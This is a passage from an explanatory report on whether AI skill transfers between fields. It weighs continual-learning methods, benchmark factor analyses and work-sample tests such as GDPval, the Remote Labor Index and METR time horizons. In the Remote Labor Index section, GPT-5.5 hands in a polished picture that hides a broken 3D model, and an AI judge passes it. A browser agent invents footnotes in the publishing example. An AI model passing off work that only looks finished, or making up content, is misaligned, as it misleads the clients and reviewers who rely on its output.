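However, the method can only pass on what the teacher learned. If the model drew the wrong lesson from the week, training will make the error permanent. The teacher's corrections are also of little use when the student goes wrong early in an attempt, because the teacher is then grading steps that follow from a mistake it would never have made. A proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

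In a test of learning new facts from articles in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the student reached 89% accuracy when the teacher could see both the article and a worked answer, but 75% when the teacher could see only the article. This result is more worrying for office use, because firms have plenty of documents but far fewer worked answers to the questions their staff will face. A related version, described in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), instead gives the teacher feedback such as error messages, which programmers get all day but most other workers don't.

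*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* finds that even self-distillation causes severe forgetting when developers push for the last gains on a new task. The early work, which presented it as a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting, now looks too optimistic. A model that learned at work would repeat this process, perhaps every week, so small losses could add up.

Another difficulty is that updating a model's weights takes far more examples than learning within a session, where one example can be enough to teach a rule. Patel points out that the successful products that learn from use have each learned one thing from a huge number of users. Cursor's code-completion model, for instance, learns which suggested edits programmers accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. He knows of no product that learns different things for different customers. Such a product would probably need separate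 weights for each firm, because shared weights might reveal one client's information to another.

Patel's more speculative answer is that a model could practise in simulations it builds for itself, which he calls dreaming. He cites EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for every real step, and so would probably beat a novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. The same approach might let a model get years of practice from one week in an accounts department. But it would have to simulate the department's suppliers, auditors and managers well enough for the practice to be useful, and a week may be too short to learn how they behave.

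## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

Benchmark scores are rougher evidence of transfer than training experiments, but they cover the frontier models themselves. The models that lead on one test usually lead on the others, including tests that imitate paid work, so a model that leads in law will usually lead in programming too. This is good evidence that frontier models are broadly capable, but much weaker evidence of transfer, since labs may have trained them for every kind of test.

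### How factor analysis works

Suppose that four models take three tests (the scores are invented):

| Model | Contracts | Coding | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Q | 47 | 46 | 57 | 50 |
| R | 63 | 44 | 73 | 60 |
| S | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 |

S scores highest on every test and P scores lowest, so a single number per model captures most of the table. Q averages 50, and coding scores are 10 points below the overall average, so we would predict that Q gets 40 in coding. It gets 46, perhaps because its developer concentrated on code. After adjusting for how hard each test is, differences between the models' averages account for 97% of the variation. Gaps between predicted and actual scores, like Q's 6 points, account for the rest.

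Factor analysis does this more flexibly. It treats each score, measured relative to the test's average, as

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The factor is one number per model, and a test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on that number. If models that scored higher on coding than the factor predicts also did so on mathematics, the analyst could add a second factor to capture that. The method comes from the study of human intelligence, where a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation across mental tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

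A strong common factor does not mean that scores are high. If every chemistry score in the table were 40 points lower, the correlations would not change, even though P would score zero in chemistry. The factor also does not explain why the scores move together.

### One factor across twelve benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under the same conditions. In July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu used twelve benchmarks and kept the 421 configurations that had scores on enough tests. Eight of the benchmarks cover areas such as science, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, are GDPval and tests of command-line work, banking procedures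 and customer service with software tools. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. (A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) If *p* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the best single summary accounts for this share of the variation:

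share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p.

For twelve unrelated tests, the share would be only 8%. With correlations of 0.79 it would be 81%, and Zhu measured 79.4%.

Zhu tested whether further factors were more than noise by comparing the scores with random numbers in a table of the same size. The first component had a strength of 9.53, well above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second had a strength of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so one factor was enough. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, and the models that did well on work-like tests mostly did well on everything.

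Zhu also extracted three factors, although the rule did not support this. All four economic benchmarks depended most on the same factor, but so did a test of broad knowledge. Even with the extra factors, there is little sign of a skill specific to paid work.

Other studies find a similar common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models, though it is the least independent of these studies because it used the same leaderboard. In Epoch AI's own collection of scores, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

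The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. But most of this research finds a large first factor, and the smaller ones are harder to identify.

### Why release dates matter

Scores on different benchmarks could correlate simply because they all rise over time. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. A model from 2026 beats one from 2024 at both law and coding, even if progress in the two fields has separate causes.

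Zhu therefore fitted a line through each benchmark's scores over time and replaced every score with its distance from that line. Suppose models released in July average 60 in coding and 50 in law. A July model that scores 66 in coding and 55 in law gets +6 and +5. Factor analysis of these distances shows whether models that beat their contemporaries on one benchmark also beat them on others.

Scores on different benchmarks still tend to rise together. In the three-factor version, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but it remained the only factor stronger than noise. The change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu used one entry per model instead of one per setting, the share fell from 90.2% to about 66%.

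Krakauer found a smaller fall, from 90% to 77%, among 19 older models on five benchmarks. He also reports that the common factor weakened after reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. This would fit with labs increasingly specialising through reinforcement learning. However, four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges, and some of the tests were becoming too easy to separate the best models.

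The adjustment can also remove evidence of real breadth. If a new training method improves every skill at once, later models will score higher on everything, and subtracting the trend discards that improvement. But the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of differences between labs' budgets. A rich lab's model may beat its contemporaries at everything only because the lab paid for more training in every domain.

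### Predicting scores on work-like tests

As a stricter check, Zhu hid the scores on each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, cutting the squared error by about a sixth, so differences between models beyond general strength also help somewhat to predict scores.

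That improvement is fragile, since it appeared with linear methods but reversed with decision-tree methods, which made worse predictions overall. It was also slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks than for the economic ones. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, leaving the other three available for the prediction, so the result doesn't show that academic tests alone can predict performance on work-like tasks.

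In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a worker in 43 of the 44 occupations in GDPval and write 50 questions for each that such a worker might ask. They then ranked ten models on each set of questions. The rankings correlated with GDPval's rankings for the same occupation at 0.67 on average. In most comparisons, the new questions predicted GDPval at least as well as general benchmarks did, but not all of the differences were statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for any one occupation would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

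Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even when the models do much better in some occupations than in others. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions about 116 occupations, based on sources such as regulators and licensing bodies. Its overall ranking of models correlated with GDPval's at 0.90, but the leading models answered about 78–80% of the questions correctly for healthcare practitioners and only 36–43% for office and administrative support. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% overall but zero for actuaries and sheet metal workers. There are only about four questions per occupation, so a zero may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the larger groups. Knowing which model is best would do little for an employer in a field where even the leading models score poorly.

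### Broad ability or broad coaching

The invented table also illustrates the main objection to this evidence. Even if skills in contracts, coding and chemistry were unrelated, the scores could be the same as if each model had one underlying ability. This could happen if each lab bought practice in all three in proportion to its budget, and S's developer had a much larger budget than P's.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" world, in which a single ability drives every score, from a "contingent" one, in which labs pay to develop each skill separately. The post finds a hint of the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern among models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's Claude models were better at operating software than their general level would predict, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents,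 but the pattern was only borderline significant.

Developers can coach a model for a benchmark without cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes leaking a test's questions from training on material relevant to the test. NVIDIA did the latter when it generated practice questions from public benchmarks. Such training is legitimate, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

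Familiarity with a test can have a large effect on scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared an open mathematics model with versions that had undergone further training in reasoning. The reported scores of the further-trained versions were about 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then familiarised all the models with the test by training each on one solved example, and then on the test's questions without the answers. In the second step, they rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap almost vanished, so most of it had probably come from familiarity with the test. One version, which had been trained to imitate a stronger model, did keep an advantage.

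In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 open models equal coaching on 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using the same examples for every model. The common factor became stronger, as the first component's share of the variance in scores rose from 70% to 86%. Average agreement between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. If coaching had created the common factor, equal coaching should have weakened it. For these models, uneven coaching had been hiding part of the common factor.

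This experiment is the best evidence here against the view that the factor reflects only coaching. But the models were small and fairly old, with at most 14 billion weights, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Because the experiment measured how well models do after training for each test, it suggests that some models have a broad aptitude for learning, but a lab might still have to supply examples from every field to make use of that aptitude.

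Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that their developers have not trained them for, and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Wan and colleagues provide a rough substitute. They ranked models on 20 work activities for which they had found plenty of questions in public chat logs, and on 20 for which they had not. The two rankings correlated at 0.86. If labs train mostly on what users commonly ask, this suggests broad ability. However, the search missed many relevant conversations, and a language model wrote the questions for both sets, so the second set may have been fairly familiar to the models.

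### The jobs that benchmarks leave out

A common factor can only describe the kinds of work that benchmarks include. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They had a language model match a representative sample of the tasks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. When human annotators checked 90 examples, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

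The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get very little attention even when much of their work takes place on a computer:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of skills. A large share of the examples involve getting information or working with computers, while few involve dealing with other people. Foody's rough guess was that most tasks in most jobs involve other people, so a high average across these benchmarks is weak evidence of how well AI can do a large part of ordinary work.

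According to Wang and colleagues, the imbalance exists mainly because researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. These tasks are also the easiest for labs to turn into training environments. The common factor may therefore extend across grindable work, in Patel's sense, but be much weaker outside it, and more benchmarks of the same kind would not reveal this.

Cheap synthetic questions can fill some of the gaps. Wan and colleagues generated questions covering all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, and estimate that their evaluation questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. But they kept only questions that contained all the information needed for an answer. A manager who has to find out why a project is late rarely starts with all that information, and may have to get it from people who are reluctant to share it.

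## Tests on samples of paid work

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do ordinary paid work is to give it some and ask people in that line of work to judge the result. Several groups have run such tests, and in February 2026 the best scores on three prominent ones were 74%, 30% and 4%. Models usually do well when a task is written and self-contained. They do much worse when they have to find the relevant facts themselves or deliver a finished project, though their scores on projects have risen fast.

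### Thousands of short written tasks

The broadest test comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered 12,078 concrete examples of 6,648 tasks from O*NET. Five language models, drawn from a pool of 41, attempted each example. Experienced workers then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would judge them. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

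Across all 41 models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share usable without edits ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Labs pay lawyers to write practice tasks and have much less reason to pay mechanics, so if skill came mainly from such practice, we would expect models to do better at legal work than at repair. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the repair tasks cover just the written side of a physical trade, which may be easier than legal analysis.

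Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave, which suddenly makes a whole group of tasks automatable, or a rising tide, which improves performance everywhere at once. The answer depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They estimated that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−x), with x = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T),

where T is the number of minutes a person would need. This gives 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a task of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Near the average success rate, making a task ten times as long costs about 6.6 percentage points.

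Because the curve is this flat, success rates rise gradually on tasks of every length as models improve. If it were steep, a modest improvement would take models from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding. Newer frontier models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, Mertens and colleagues expect models to succeed at 88–97% of such text-based work by 2030, though they regard this as an upper bound.

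This is good evidence that models are broadly capable. A model skilled only in code and mathematics could not have produced usable answers to half the legal tasks and two-thirds of the repair tasks. The results are weaker evidence of transfer, since pretraining data contain text about almost every occupation.

The 60% is also not the share of the economy's work that AI can do. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen the O*NET tasks and kept only those on which it predicted a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. The examples were self-contained, whereas a real employee often has to ask other people for information before starting. The raters also only imagined a manager's reaction, and a real manager might accept a report and discover a month later that one of its figures was wrong. The raters scored only the models' answers, so it is hard to know how often a manager would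 accept an employee's first draft without edits.

### Comparing models with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with people. From the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, OpenAI chose 44 occupations in which much of the work is digital, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators compiles a report on an insurance claim. The tasks took professionals about seven hours each on average. Other experts compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and either chose the better one or declared a tie.

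GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won or tied 13.7% of these comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a TechCrunch reprint. When OpenAI published its first results in September 2025, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored highest, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By February 2026, the best score had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

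GPT-5.2 Pro earned that score by winning 60% of its comparisons, tying 14% and losing 26%, so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's. A second professional as good as the first would win 43% and tie 14%, assuming the same tie rate, for a score of 57%.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a harder version drawn from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

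High scores on the original test may partly reflect practice on similar tasks, which developers can buy, as NVIDIA did. About 5% of the test's own tasks have probably also become easier with time. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

How long a model works on a task also affects its score. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, which compares models head to head and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between them. Yet it scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of business workflows (69% to 60%) and reasoning over professional documents (31% to 27%). It averaged 24 turns on GDPval tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6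 Sol, so it may have scored lower there because it stopped sooner rather than because it was less capable.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses work that clients paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork supplied 550 past projects, and the organisers kept 240, worth $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and the average was 28.9 hours. In one project, the client sends a voiceover and asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In another, the client sends a scanned plan, photos and measurements and asks for an accurate floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

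The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three reviewers vote on whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge that it is. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between the reviewers.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 4.17% in early 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. Fable 5 is still the newest model on the leaderboard, but Anthropic has released two successors, so the current rate is probably higher.

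Some of this rise came from giving the agents more time and resources. The first agents had an hour and up to $30 of computing per project. By July they had 24 hours, $50 (or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5), a graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised the work until it judged it acceptable. But more time did little by itself. Brand and Burnham point out that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, despite having better software and a much longer time limit than the first agents.

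The early agents succeeded mostly at audio work such as separating vocals from music, at making logos and other images, and at writing reports and retrieving data. Of their failures, 45.6% involved amateurish work and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. Some involved both. The July models drew more accurate floor plans and made smoother animations, but even Fable 5's best-looking work had flaws that a client would notice, such as the crudely rounded prongs on its engagement ring.

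GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of the bathroom that it delivered, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen, untextured block. A reviewer has to open the 3D model to notice this. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its reviewers with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. The judge had matched people's verdicts on earlier models, so a test that relies on automated judges could exaggerate progress as models get better at producing work that looks finished.

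The low scores fit the view that skill stays close to what labs train for. Labs have concentrated on code and office work, whereas most RLI projects are multimedia, because the organisers needed work that reviewers could assess by looking or listening. But the scores could also reflect the software available to the agents. Photoshop and several other professional programs don't run on the Linux computers the agents use, so an agent often has to use a weaker substitute, which would make a freelancer's work worse too.

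### Professional work in cluttered files

RLI and GDPval give the agent everything it needs and little else. In APEX-Agents, Mercor's collection of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, the agent has to find the relevant material among duplicates, abandoned drafts and files about other clients. For example, it might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains an unrelated client's papers and other countries' privacy rules. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%, although experts need only about two hours per task. Brand and Burnham suspect the score would have been higher with a simpler set of tools, because agents had to learn and manage 79 unfamiliar tools.

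*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more fields, with 1,490 tasks across 55 fields of digital work. The tasks come from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Software checks most of the answers against the expert's own, and a serious error can reduce the score to zero. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine earn nothing if they would make the tool collide with something, even if the finished part would be smooth.

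The best agent in the June 2026 paper, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. It also scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, so skill at the command line evidently wasn't enough to complete most of the professional projects.

Sun and colleagues classified the failures of another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. In about three-quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. Sun and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge of the field rather than trouble carrying out a plan. About a third of the tasks call mainly for graphical software, such as a design program, but agents tended to write a script instead.

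Scores also varied by field. Counting partial credit, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored about 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues think training partly explains this, since developers give models far more practice with tools in areas close to programming. That would be evidence for confinement, but no one outside the labs can check that explanation, and some fields have very few tasks, including law and education with two each in the current version.

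Agents improved quickly over the following months. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.6% of the tasks (Berkeley RDI, *Agentic AI Weekly*, 2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 38.2% (Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam*). In November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on a revised version of the test, 45.9% (Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*).

The revision seems to have made the test easier. Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on the new version, 5 points more than on the old one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6%, compared with 34.2% on the old one. A fairer measure of progress is the rise from 24.0% to 38.2% on the original version, which is still large for a few months. Labs may also have begun to train for this kind of task. OpenAI made *Agents' Last Exam* its main outside evaluation when it released GPT-5.6. These scores also come from the public tasks.

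In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a harder test, GDPx, which covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, law and finance. The best model passed only 12% of the test, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. One finance task gives the agent an invented private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The facts are scattered across some 2,000 files.

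Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The overall scores understate some models' skill because their safety filters blocked part of the work. Opus 5.5 came first overall, but GPT-6 Astra would have led if the scores had excluded cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters intervened.

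### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks a model can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to the model's success rate. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

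*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR finds that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers, by as much as individual workers differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between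 12 and 62 hours.

The measure also depends on success falling clearly as tasks get longer, because otherwise there is no length at which it drops to half. Success does fall this way in software, but not in all work. On RLI, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. They fail at transcribing music and testing live games, which take a professional little time, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

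On the MIT tasks, the slope exists but is so slight that the formula gives odd results. The chance of success falls to 50% when

T = 10^(1.02 / 0.27) ≈ 6,000 minutes,

or 100 hours. That is the average for 41 models that are now at least a year old, including small ones, and it is far beyond METR's figure for any model of that period. It doesn't mean that those models could do 100-hour projects. When a curve is almost flat, a small change in its height moves the crossing point a long way.

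This also explains why Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of only 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's. The success rate falls by 6.6 points with each tenfold increase in task length, so a gain of 10 points is equivalent to about one and a half tenfold increases in length, or five doublings. The success rate rose only from 60% to 70% over the 15 months they studied, but that still amounts to one doubling every three months. Doubling times from different kinds of work are therefore not comparable.

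METR has also tried tasks that software can't score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results support Patel's argument about grindable work, because labs cannot easily run thousands of scored attempts at having a useful idea. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may be temporary.

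A similar gap appeared in computer use. In early 2026, METR's horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon would be three minutes. The two horizons were growing at about the same rate, which suggests that AI was improving at screen work but was several years behind its level in software.

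Horizons are shorter on real work even in AI research, the field that the labs know best. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents still failed slightly more than half of the tasks in the shorter group, so their time horizon on this work was probably about two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success also fell by 11 points when task length doubled, compared with about 2 points on the MIT tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses these data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success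 rates, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. All of this is technical work at one company, and labs have trained models most for coding. An employer therefore can't infer from a model's skill in a field such as software which tasks in that field it can take over.

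### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Typical human time | Where the information is | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | 1–10 hours | In the task | A manager would probably use it unedited | 60% (average of 41 models, 2024–2025) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | In the task or on the web | An expert likes it at least as much as a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
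| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | In cluttered files | It meets the points in a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | In the client's brief and files | A client would accept it as readily as a professional's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| *Agents' Last Exam* v1.1 | Hours to weeks | In the task and its files | It earns full marks from the grading software | 45.9% (November 2026) |
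| GDPx | Up to a working day | In up to thousands of files | It passes on a single attempt | 12% (November 2026) |

Except in the first row, each score is the best on its test at the date shown. As the factor analyses suggest, a model that leads on one test usually does well on the others, so the tests differ mainly in their estimates of how much work models can do. Release dates explain little of this difference. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents (30%) and RLI (4%). Task length doesn't explain it either, since experts take less than a third as long on APEX-Agents tasks as on GDPval tasks.

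Models seem to do much worse when they have to find the information themselves, and law is the clearest example. Models from 2024 and 2025 gave usable answers to about half of the MIT study's legal tasks, which were self-contained. In November 2026, much stronger models scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks. That same month, the best model passed 46% of SnorkelLegal, another test of legal workflows. Quoting only one of these results could make AI look either nearly ready for legal work or useless at it.

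The tests also differ in how they treat small errors. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. All-or-nothing marking lowers scores most on long projects. If an agent got each part of a project right 95% of the time (an invented figure) and its errors were independent, it would complete a ten-part project 60% of the time and a thirty-part project only 21% of the time. On GDPval, a model can make a mistake and still win if the professional's work is worse. SemiAnalysis notes that the experts who judge GDPval gave the same verdict only 71% of the time on a sample of tasks.

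A strict standard is appropriate when a client needs a finished product and cannot check it, while a more lenient one makes sense when a knowledgeable employee will correct the draft, which is how many people use AI. The same model can get different results under the two standards, and the more relevant result for an employer is the one that matches how the firm would use the model.

The choice of tasks pushes the scores further apart. The MIT study kept tasks that GPT-4 predicted AI would help with. Mercor's experts used language models to make APEX-Agents tasks harder. The 14 companies that wrote GDPx's tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit from showing where models fail. RLI paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old project, which may have been too little to get the most valuable ones. The tests aren't random samples of paid work, and their scores don't measure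 the share of work that AI could take over.

Score changes on a single test are more informative. Since 2024, scores have risen on every test given to several generations of models, across writing, law, design, engineering and finance. If skill were strictly confined to a few domains, some of these scores would have stayed flat. But labs have been buying practice tasks in many of the same fields, so the higher scores are not by themselves evidence that skill transfers between domains.

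### From tasks to jobs

Even a perfect score on GDPval would not mean that AI could do the 44 jobs. Brand and Burnham argue that the tests leave out much of what makes those jobs difficult. In the tests, an agent gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An account manager preparing a quote would more likely speak to the customer first, learn that the stated requirements were wrong, check what discount the company allowed and revise the quote after a colleague objected.

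Writing instructions complete enough for a test is a large part of many jobs. Once someone has decided what a report should cover, which figures to trust and what a good answer would contain, the remaining work may be the easiest part to hand over. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs rather than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more on planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

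In early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI ran a less formal test by giving agents three tasks from his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and considered whether he would use the result.

The first task was to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. The second was to write a newsletter article from data he supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 left out some of the survey's questions and gave explanations without evidence. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

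Agents did worst at the third and dullest task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter platform Substack, which takes him about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's browser agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. In a benchmark, that mistake would have counted as one failed task out of several hundred.

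| Task | His estimate of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These are one person's judgements about agents that newer models have surpassed. He chose tasks he expected to be hard, and he admits he could have done more to help the agents succeed. But even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, which suggests the problem remains.

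He doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. If a model learned to write better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the staff would spend less time preparing questions and more time thinking of good follow-ups during the conversation. He expects this to repeat, with each automated task exposing another that nobody had thought to test.

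## Experiments with workers who use AI

In tests like GDPval, a model works alone, but an employee using it can supply the facts it lacks and correct its mistakes. In experiments with such employees, AI speeds up many kinds of desk work, and newer models seem to help more than older ones. AI also lets people do some of the work of other occupations, though less well when that work is very different from their own.

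In the strongest of these studies, researchers choose at random who may use AI. The groups with and without it are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their results that is too large to be chance must come from the AI.

### Early results

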